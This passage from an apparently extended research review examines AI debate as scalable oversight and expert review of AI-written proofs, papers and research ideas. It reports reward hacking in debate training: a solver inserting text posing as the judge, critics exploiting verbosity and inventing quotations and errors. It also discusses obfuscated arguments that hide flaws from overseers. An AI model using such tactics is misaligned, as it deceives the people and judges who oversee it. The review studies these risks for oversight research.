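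Discussion among LLM judges sometimes favoured the wrong side. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each to start from either a true or a false general belief. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer when the panel discussed the debate.

| Panel | Minority judge was right and gave way | Minority judge was wrong and gave way |
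|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges with the right answer gave it up more often than judges with the wrong answer did, even though they had been more confident. Carro and colleagues say that false positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges told to hold a false belief may have stuck to their instructions more firmly. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and the reversal was clear with seven judges. The judges in these mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so it is uncertain whether the mix of models or the mix of roles caused the reversal. The experiments did not test whether like-minded groups of people behave the same way.

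### What a verdict is worth

One way to compare these results is to convert each accuracy into a likelihood ratio. If judges are as likely to reject a true claim as to accept a false one, a judge with accuracy a accepts a share a of true claims and 1 − a of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is a / (1 − a).

| Experiment | Debaters' evidence | Before or without debate | With a consultant | After debate | Likelihood ratio after debate |
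|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | Close to 50% | 74% | 84% | 5.3 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Verified quotations | Close to 50% | 80% | 78% | 3.5 |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% | 7.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% | 2.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, individuals | No supplied text | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% | 1.4 |
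| Carro and colleagues, weighted votes | No supplied text | 45.8% | Not tested | 65.3% | 1.9 |

If a claim had a 20% chance of being true, a favourable verdict would raise that chance to 65% with the highest ratio (7.3), but only to 25% with the lowest (1.4).

When both answers have an advocate, it is fair to assume that judges are equally likely to err whichever answer is correct. In consultancy, judges tend to side with the only advocate they hear. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that their judges sided with the consultant about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 63% when the consultant was wrong. The judges were therefore about 1.3 times as likely to agree with a consultant who was right as with one who was wrong, rather than the 1.5 times that an accuracy of 60% would suggest if errors were equal.

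The ratios also include what judges already knew. In the COVID-19 study, judges' answers had a ratio of 1.7 before the debate, so most of the final 2.3 was already present. In the reading experiments with human debaters, judges had almost no idea of the answer beforehand, so nearly all of the 5.3 came from the debate.

The experiments in the table differed in many ways besides whether quotations were verified, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of verification. Michael and colleagues drew their judges from the same small group as their debaters, and told them the right answer after each debate. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who gave the best explanations and agreed most with the others. The other two teams recruited people online, and most of Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one debate. The models also ranged from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5,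 and accuracy was lowest in the experiment with the newest debaters.

The choice of questions may matter even more. Researchers who used the stories picked questions on which careful readers had agreed, so each had an answer in the text. The scientific statements came from Carro and colleagues themselves, and experts in each field did not check them. Nobody has had the same judges assess the same questions with and without verified quotations, which would be the most direct way to measure how much the quotations help human judges.

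### When debate helps

Experiments with LLM judges don't measure how accurate people would be, but they are cheap enough to run on many kinds of question. Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions, and judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all of them. They warn that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so they also had judges answer without any help. Debate clearly improved on unaided answers when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. It had little or no advantage on mathematics, logic and other questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Even on the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate when they were given the text than after a debate.

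In another setup, the AI systems chose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. A consultant arguing alone convinced the judge about equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of about 1). When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges were somewhat less likely to accept right answers and much less likely to accept wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second model criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models they tested, adding the critic made the judge more accurate, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the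 judge rejected about as many right solutions as before.

In these three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work through the program with that input. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when there was a critic, summarising the disagreement instead.

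These results fit the ones from human judges. Debate helps when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't, and the judge can verify it once a debater points it out. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate did not reliably help their LLM judges because many of them probably knew the facts already, so the debaters had little to tell them. However, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, five combinations are too few to establish a rule. The critics that helped also belonged to the most capable combinations. Elasky and colleagues have not tested whether the same conditions matter for questions that no program can check, such as conceptual alignment claims.

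A debate might not need to be long if an opponent's knowledge is what matters. Judges did just as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the solution and one critique. The one-turn debates that Parrish and colleagues tried with people had not helped at all, but a judge who can run through a program to test an objection does not need the other side's reply.

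## When does debate reward rhetoric over truth?

A debater can win by exposing the other side's errors, but also by presenting a weak case attractively or building a case so large that nobody can find what is wrong with it. Both of these latter tactics have worked on human judges. When researchers trained AI debaters against an LLM judge, the debaters learned to exploit its weaknesses unless the rules stopped them.

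### Changing the style of one side

Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in one of four short detective stories, which the judge had not read. One system accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often thought guilty. Each side set out facts from the story, then argued its case, then answered the other. Judges earned a small bonus for picking the culprit.

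Some debates were plain on both sides. In the others, a model rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in a style that exploits a known bias, while the openings and the other side's text stayed the same. The rewritten side was right in half of these debates.

| Style of the rewritten side | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: organises the case around facts from the opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
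| Fallacies: uses faulty reasoning, such as false dilemmas | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon: adds technical or legal terms but no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity: makes the case at greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it was the rewritten side and 49.7% when its opponent was. The overall shift of 8.6 points is half that difference. Only about 75 people judged each style, so no single style had a significant effect, and the differences between the styles could easily be due to chance.

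In the statistical model, rewriting a side's arguments multiplied its odds of winning by an estimated 1.44. If this held in other debates and only the side with the wrong answer used such a style, the likelihood ratio of a verdict would be divided by 1.44. The ratio would fall from 5.3 to 3.7 for human debates with verified quotations, and from 1.4 to about 1 for AI debates on unfamiliar science, which would make the verdict in those AI debates worthless as evidence. If both sides used the style equally, the effects should roughly cancel.

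The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller than 8.6 points, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed at least one of six LLM judges' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. But training debaters to win would also select for whatever sways the judge, so the result may still be a fair guide to trained debaters. The verbose versions also added a supporting reason, so they changed more than style. The study used only four stories, and its results might not carry over to other mysteries, let alone to scientific arguments.

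The published counts also imply that judges were right in only 52% of all the debates and 51% of those without special rhetoric, so debate gave the truth almost no advantage here. This may be because the researchers chose innocent suspects who looked guilty. The experiment had no consultancy condition, so it doesn't show whether judges would have done better or worse with a single adviser.

### Speaking order and what judges noticed

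Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the mysteries and always second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier.

The LLM judges' verdicts give no sign that the second pair was harder. In the plain debates, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second. But the samples are small, and the mysteries that are hard for LLMs may not be the ones that are hard for people. Running each debate in both orders would separate the two explanations.

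Most judges did not recognise the rhetoric. After giving their verdict, 30% of those who had read a rewritten debate correctly named the rewritten side. About 55% of this group reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain debate.

Judges who correctly identified the rewritten side had voted for it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the style may have made them less susceptible to it, but people may also be inclined to call a side biased once they have rejected it. These judges were no better at finding the culprit, because the rewritten side was right half of the time. A judge who distrusts polished arguments will reject some true claims along with the false ones. Even the most confident judges were right less than half of the time.

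The researchers analysed written explanations from 242 judges. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference comes from a story about a stolen necklace, in which the marks of pointed heels in a carpet identified the thief. For that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In another story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, and in the remaining two hardly anyone cited it. Attending to physical evidence probably helps when it identifies the culprit, but it did not stop judges from being swayed by rhetoric, since those who relied on it still chose the rewritten side 69% of the time.

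### Errors that nobody can find

An argument can also mislead through its structure. In the debate about counting primes, the opponent knew which half of the range contained the mistake, but an opponent may not know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates between people on physics questions, such as how a ball on a string would move. In these debates, a dishonest debater could often make an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge could locate.

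Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false answer with a hundred plausible steps, all of which must be true for the answer to follow. Exactly one step is false, and the dishonest debater doesn't know which. The honest debater is sure that the answer is wrong, perhaps from experience with similar problems, but can't find the false step. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has about a 1% chance of being false.

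The judge has time to check one step, and the honest debater picks step 37. The judge has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong with it, which would make the objection look baseless. Halving the argument repeatedly, as in the prime-number debate, doesn't help, because the honest debater has to guess which half contains the error. After about seven guesses, the debate reaches a single step, which also has about a 1% chance of being the false one.

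Now suppose that all hundred steps are true, and a dishonest critic insists that there must be an error somewhere. The judge sees much the same thing: a long argument, an objection that can't say where the error is, and a step that turns out to be correct. Only the number of steps checked can distinguish the two cases. If the judge checks k steps and finds no error, the likelihood ratio in favour of the argument is:

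P(no error found | all steps true) / P(no error found | one step false) = 1 / (1 − k/100)

If a 100-step argument has a 50% chance of being sound and otherwise contains one flawed step, a judge who checks five random steps and finds them all correct can raise the probability that it is sound to only 51%. Fifty correct steps raise it to 67% and ninety raise it to 91%, but a judge who can check ninety steps has little need for a debate.

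A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could still claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both sides would know that one of these assertions is false, but neither could feasibly work out which. The honest debater could object that an argument of this kind can easily hide an error, and sometimes the judge will be able to see why. Barnes and Christiano expect the honest side to win this particular debate by explaining that factors are much harder to find than errors in the proof that the test works.

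In the physics debates, both sides' arguments were long and depended on many steps, so the honest arguments were not obviously different from the dishonest ones. In one example, about 30 steps had been written out, and these were fewer than half of the total. Where the argument reached claims simple enough to judge, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

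Experts may also be justified in believing a claim they can't defend step by step to a layperson, because their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. A reviewer who feels sure the argument about hidden goals is wrong but can't find the false step is in the same position as the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano use a few physics questions to show that the problem can arise, but they give no error rates to show how often it does. Barnes has since said that the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that drew on several independent lines of evidence.

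### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question a person can answer directly. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's mistake and loses if it is wrong, and larger mistakes count for more.

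In the hundred-step case, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false, give each step a 99% chance of being true, and reject the conclusion. The prover might reply that step 37 deserves more than 99%. The prover then gains 0.01 if the step is true, which is very likely, and loses 0.99 if it is the false one. The expected gain is zero, so a prover that doesn't know where the error is can't benefit from hiding it.

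Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computation. The computation grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each stage, so the prover has to divide its argument into only a few claims at a time.

They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if its argument is stable. Suppose each of the smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if:

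P(conclusion judged wrongly) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of a hundred steps to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to reject the conclusion. The estimator can defeat such an argument even when every step is true. The protocol therefore rejects some sound arguments in order to avoid accepting obfuscated ones.

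The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim in its own argument. The whole proof treats the human judge as an oracle, meaning the judge's final decision counts as the truth. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes replied that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she does not think the protocol does this for the original physics examples. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes debate as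 among the most promising approaches to scalable oversight but says all existing protocols, including this one, are insufficient in some way.

How much this matters for conceptual claims about alignment depends on how often the arguments for them are stable. The argument about hidden goals is less stable than a collection of studies, because it fails if its definition of a hidden goal is wrong, however good the rest is. A researcher could make it more stable by adding separate reasons for the same conclusion.

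No protocol of this kind corrects a mistake that people would make even with unlimited time. Irving warns that systematic human bias can undermine safety before the debate rules have any effect. His example is organisations that plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, where people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". A judge with that bias could see every relevant argument and still accept a false claim that a method is safe.

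### Training debaters against a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward in place of human ratings. Reward hacking is learning to exploit errors in the reward instead of getting better at the task. All the judges in this study were language models, so the results are only indirect evidence of how this training would affect human judges.

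Researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model judged whether its answers were right. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge saw both the solution and the criticism. The solver's reward was the share of eight separate judgments in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

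| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened with more training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as reward rose |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Correct answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. Peak accuracy rose by only about two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed high as training continued. Without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they could not stop training there.

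The judge could also tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer when it saw a critique. Without a critic, the solver learned to include text written as if it came from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution did this. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long responses. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that critics in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also learned to win with spurious objections, even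 as the solver's accuracy rose.

Training also made the critic less honest. The standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did at first but rarely did by the end, because confirming them brought no reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic began inventing quotations and errors, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable, although it had not helped the standard judge.

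In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or inconsistent. The advantage truth has in a debate therefore depends on both the critic's ability to find a good objection and the judge's ability to recognise one.

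### Why more persuasive debaters sometimes help

These results seem to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made LLM judges more accurate. The strength of the selection may explain part of the difference. Khan and colleagues selected among arguments from a model that had not been trained for debate, so they could find only tactics it already used. Training repeatedly rewards a successful tactic until it becomes common. The critic in the mathematics experiment also lost the habit of conceding, which Khan and colleagues' models kept.

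Another likely reason is that Khan and colleagues' debaters could use verified quotations, which are easier to find for the right answer than for the wrong one. Extra length, jargon and confident bluffing are about as easy to produce for either answer. Persuasiveness should therefore go together with truth only as long as the easiest way to win is to show the judge checkable evidence.

How the judge handles an objection also matters. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, when critics helped, the judges had checked their objections. The judge's own ability at the task did not predict when a critic would help. The judge of the mathematics debates also worked through the solution and the critique step by step, while the judge without a critic came to accept unjustified claims.

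Improving both sides' rhetoric is also different from improving only one side's. Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, while Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side. In the mathematics experiment, both roles trained together, but longer critiques could only help the critic, whose task was always to attack the solution.

Developers can restrict tactics like these once they know about them, but the restrictions have drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. For example, it might take more than 150 words to explain why an argument about hidden goals rests on the wrong definition.

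## Are experts better at telling sound AI reasoning from plausible AI reasoning?

Members of the public and students gave most of the human verdicts in the experiments on persuasion and debate, but specialists review claims about alignment. There is some reason to expect specialists to do better. For example, irrelevant neuroscience impressed lay readers but not neuroscience experts. Studies of experts judging AI-written work variously test whether they can tell if a proof is correct, how good a piece of research is, or only who wrote it. Experts have caught many errors in AI-written proofs and papers, but they have been much worse at telling from a written proposal whether a research idea will work. Hardly any of these studies measure how often experts accept unsound arguments, a rate needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

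### Research ideas before and after testing

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human and AI ideas in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Forty-nine researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it generated 4,000 rough ideas and ranked the 200 or so that remained after it removed duplicates. A third set of proposals came from the AI ideas that one of the study's researchers judged best. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at identifying which of the rewritten proposals came from the AI.

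Seventy-nine NLP researchers wrote 298 blind reviews of proposals from AI and from humans, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10. They rated the AI ideas as more novel (5.6, or 5.8 for those picked by hand) than the human ones (4.9). They saw no clear difference in feasibility or expected effectiveness.

These scores measure perceived quality, and the reviewers often disagreed about it. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 66% to 72% for reviewers of full conference papers. A proposal's overall score correlated strongly with how exciting the reviewers found it (0.85) and hardly at all with its feasibility (0.10). The human ideas may also have been weaker than these researchers' usual work, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs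 on the spot.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had experts carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI. Each expert received a random idea on a topic they knew, without learning its source, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the resulting short papers blind. The table gives the average scores for these 43 ideas before and after execution, and the correlation between the two.

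| Score | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, though with so few projects this final difference was not significant. Random disagreement among reviewers can't explain the fall, because it would push some scores up and others down. On average, the experts had judged the effectiveness of the human ideas correctly but overestimated that of the AI ideas by nearly two points.

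The first reviewers were also poor at predicting which ideas within each group would work. Their predictions barely correlated with the effectiveness score, which is the closest measure to a ground truth because the second reviewers based it on experimental results. With about 20 ideas in each group, though, the true correlation could be as high as 0.5.

Reviewers' comments suggest why reading the proposals was such a poor guide to their results. Many reviewers assumed that the proposed method would work, or made their praise conditional on it. After execution, nearly all reviewers discussed the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that the first reviewers had overlooked. One AI proposal won praise for its plan to have native speakers assess the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised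 the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas did not change the result. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Poorer execution is an unlikely explanation, since reviewers gave both groups similar ratings for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

Conceptual alignment claims have no equivalent of the execution stage, so if experts overestimated one in a similar way, nothing would reveal it. But these reviewers also had to predict the results of experiments, whereas the flaw in an unsound argument is already in the text for an expert to find.

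### Experts grading AI-written proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good test of whether experts find flaws in plausible AI reasoning, because reviewers judge a proof on whether it is correct. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions. The systems produced 39 proofs. Two or three specialists reviewed each proof without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or had only small errors. An error counted as small if the referee would trust a colleague to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

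For seven of the ten problems, at least one system submitted a proof that passed. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, this does not mean that any single system solved 70% of the problems. Every submission failed on the other three, so at least 11 of the 39 proofs had serious errors or gaps. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for automatic graders, in which 13 of the 16 proofs were flawed. The test's creators selected those proofs, so 13 in 16 is not an error rate for AI proofs in general.

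The referees repeatedly found that AI systems worked through the routine parts of a proof in meticulous detail and skipped the hardest steps. In some proofs, the systems claimed that a key result followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain it. A layperson would probably find the detail reassuring, and could not tell that the missing step was the difficult one.

The 30 referees did this work at a two-day meeting, so each read about three or four proofs and had roughly half a day per proof. They found the errors they reported within hours, but other errors might take longer to find. The people who judged RLHF-trained models' answers about long passages had only three minutes.

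Checking proofs this carefully takes a lot of expert time. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI solutions to university-level problems. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) still calls human experts the gold standard for proofs and bases its main results on their grades. Automatic graders can overrate arguments that look impressive. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an LLM judge scored an elaborate argument higher than experts did, even though it never showed that certain paths do not cross, a step the proof required.

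All of these studies treat the experts' verdicts as correct, so they measure how often the AI was wrong but not how often the experts were. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) argues that reviewers' judgments must also be open to inspection and revision. The audit found no confirmed major error in the main results of OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, but it warns against assuming that people have independently reconstructed every proof.

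Experts can also correct a mistaken objection. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong and found three of them correct. After comparing these three with a longer human proof, the judge had marked them as wrong for omitting a case that the theorem did not require. The experts saw the judge's explanation along with each proof, so the review doesn't show whether they would have found the real errors on their own.

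AI authorship also removes a cue that mathematicians rely on. They learn over time which authors are careful, and read their work accordingly. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that this knowledge would not help with an AI system that produced a hundred papers a day, because the papers would all come from the same source, and that ten papers a year with computer-verified proofs would be preferable.

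### What machine-checked proofs settle

Software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but it checks only the formal version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor is ever negative. But x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1, and the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. The claim is true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would be wrong.

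Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published a Lean version alongside the written proof. At one point, the written proof limits the size of a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest statement in Lean needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that people still need to review the written proof as they would any other.

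A verified theorem may also fail to answer the question people care about. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the Navier-Stokes proof seems to qualify for the problem's million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

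Machine checking therefore leaves experts to decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant. In mathematics, they can usually start from shared definitions, but a reviewer of the argument about hidden goals would first have to settle the definition.

### Whole research papers

Writing a research paper takes judgment about what the evidence shows, even when every result is accurate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one question for each agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

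They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, but they had chosen small or artificial datasets and given up on promising ideas after weak tests. To detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed, one agent tried a few signals from inside the model. None worked, and it concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and "proof by example". A reviewer of the argument about hidden goals should look for the same mistake, since that argument also claims that something cannot happen.

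The agents had also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms. But unlike the human experts, who knew which flaws were fatal, the AI reviewers mixed the most serious problems in with minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

This is evidence that experts can catch failures, but it comes from only two cases. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers were also poor, so someone who rejected every AI paper would have reached the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make the papers more convincing, and the graders found the writing dense and confusing. A system trained to win approval might produce papers whose flaws are much harder to see.

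Few reviewers know a question as well as these graders, who had spent months on it. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

### Professional philosophers

Conceptual alignment claims often depend on definitions and thought experiments, so philosophers' training might be especially relevant to judging them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested how stable philosophers' judgments are by presenting moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair of dilemmas, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley either by switching it to a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing someone in front of it. People who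 read the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two actions alike.

The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and it even influenced which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that neither time to reflect nor self-reported expertise on the issue reduced the effect.

These studies measure consistency rather than correctness, since the dilemmas have no agreed answers. The order in which the dilemmas are presented does not affect which answer is right, so at least some of the philosophers' judgments depended on something irrelevant. But the participants were reacting to cases rather than assessing arguments, so the results do not show whether philosophers are better than others at finding a flaw in an argument.

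In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested only whether people could tell who wrote an answer. They asked the philosopher Daniel Dennett ten questions and generated four more answers to each with a version of GPT-3 trained on his writings. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey, says the experts did worse than expected.

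The experts were about four times as likely to pick Dennett's answer as any particular answer from the model (51% compared with about 12%). This ratio measures how well they identified the author, not whether the answers they picked were true. Dennett could have given a bad argument where the model gave a good one. Recognising Dennett's style or usual positions would help an expert in this test without helping them judge whether an argument is sound.

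### Where experts can learn from feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors in judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, had very different views of experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition is trustworthy only under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who forecast distant political events do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence doesn't reliably show whether their intuition is right, because people can feel sure of an intuition whether or not these conditions are met.

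Mathematicians come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Colleagues can show them an error, and proof checkers can detect one immediately. NLP researchers learn whether their own ideas work by testing them, but they may never learn the outcome of the proposals they review. This may be one reason the reviewers' scores predicted so little.

Expertise includes more than intuition, however. A specialist in alignment may know of relevant experiments that an argument leaves out. Specialists also know common errors, such as generalising from a few failed attempts, and they can build counterexamples and spend days on an argument. These advantages matter most when they reveal a flaw the specialist can demonstrate to others.

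A specialist who searches an argument for errors and finds none still has to decide how reassuring that is. That depends on how often similar arguments contain errors that a careful search would miss, and on whether AI-written errors are harder to spot than familiar human ones. Reviewers of conceptual alignment claims have little chance to learn this, because nobody can tell them later which of the arguments they accepted were unsound.

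Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients. Reviewers could be misled in a similar way if other researchers accept a claim because the reviewers approved it, and the reviewers then take that agreement as a sign that they were right.

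## What follows when a conceptual alignment claim is accepted because it convinces?

If developers use AI systems to research alignment, they will have to decide which of the results to rely on. For the conceptual part of that research, the evidence on persuasion, training, debate and expert review supports this argument:

1. Nobody can test some claims about making AI systems safe before people have to rely on them.
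2. Reviewers accept such a claim when an argument for it convinces them.
3. A reviewer's conviction is only limited evidence that the claim is true.
4. Selecting arguments for human approval makes conviction weaker evidence still.
5. Some of the claims that reviewers accept may therefore be false without anyone noticing.

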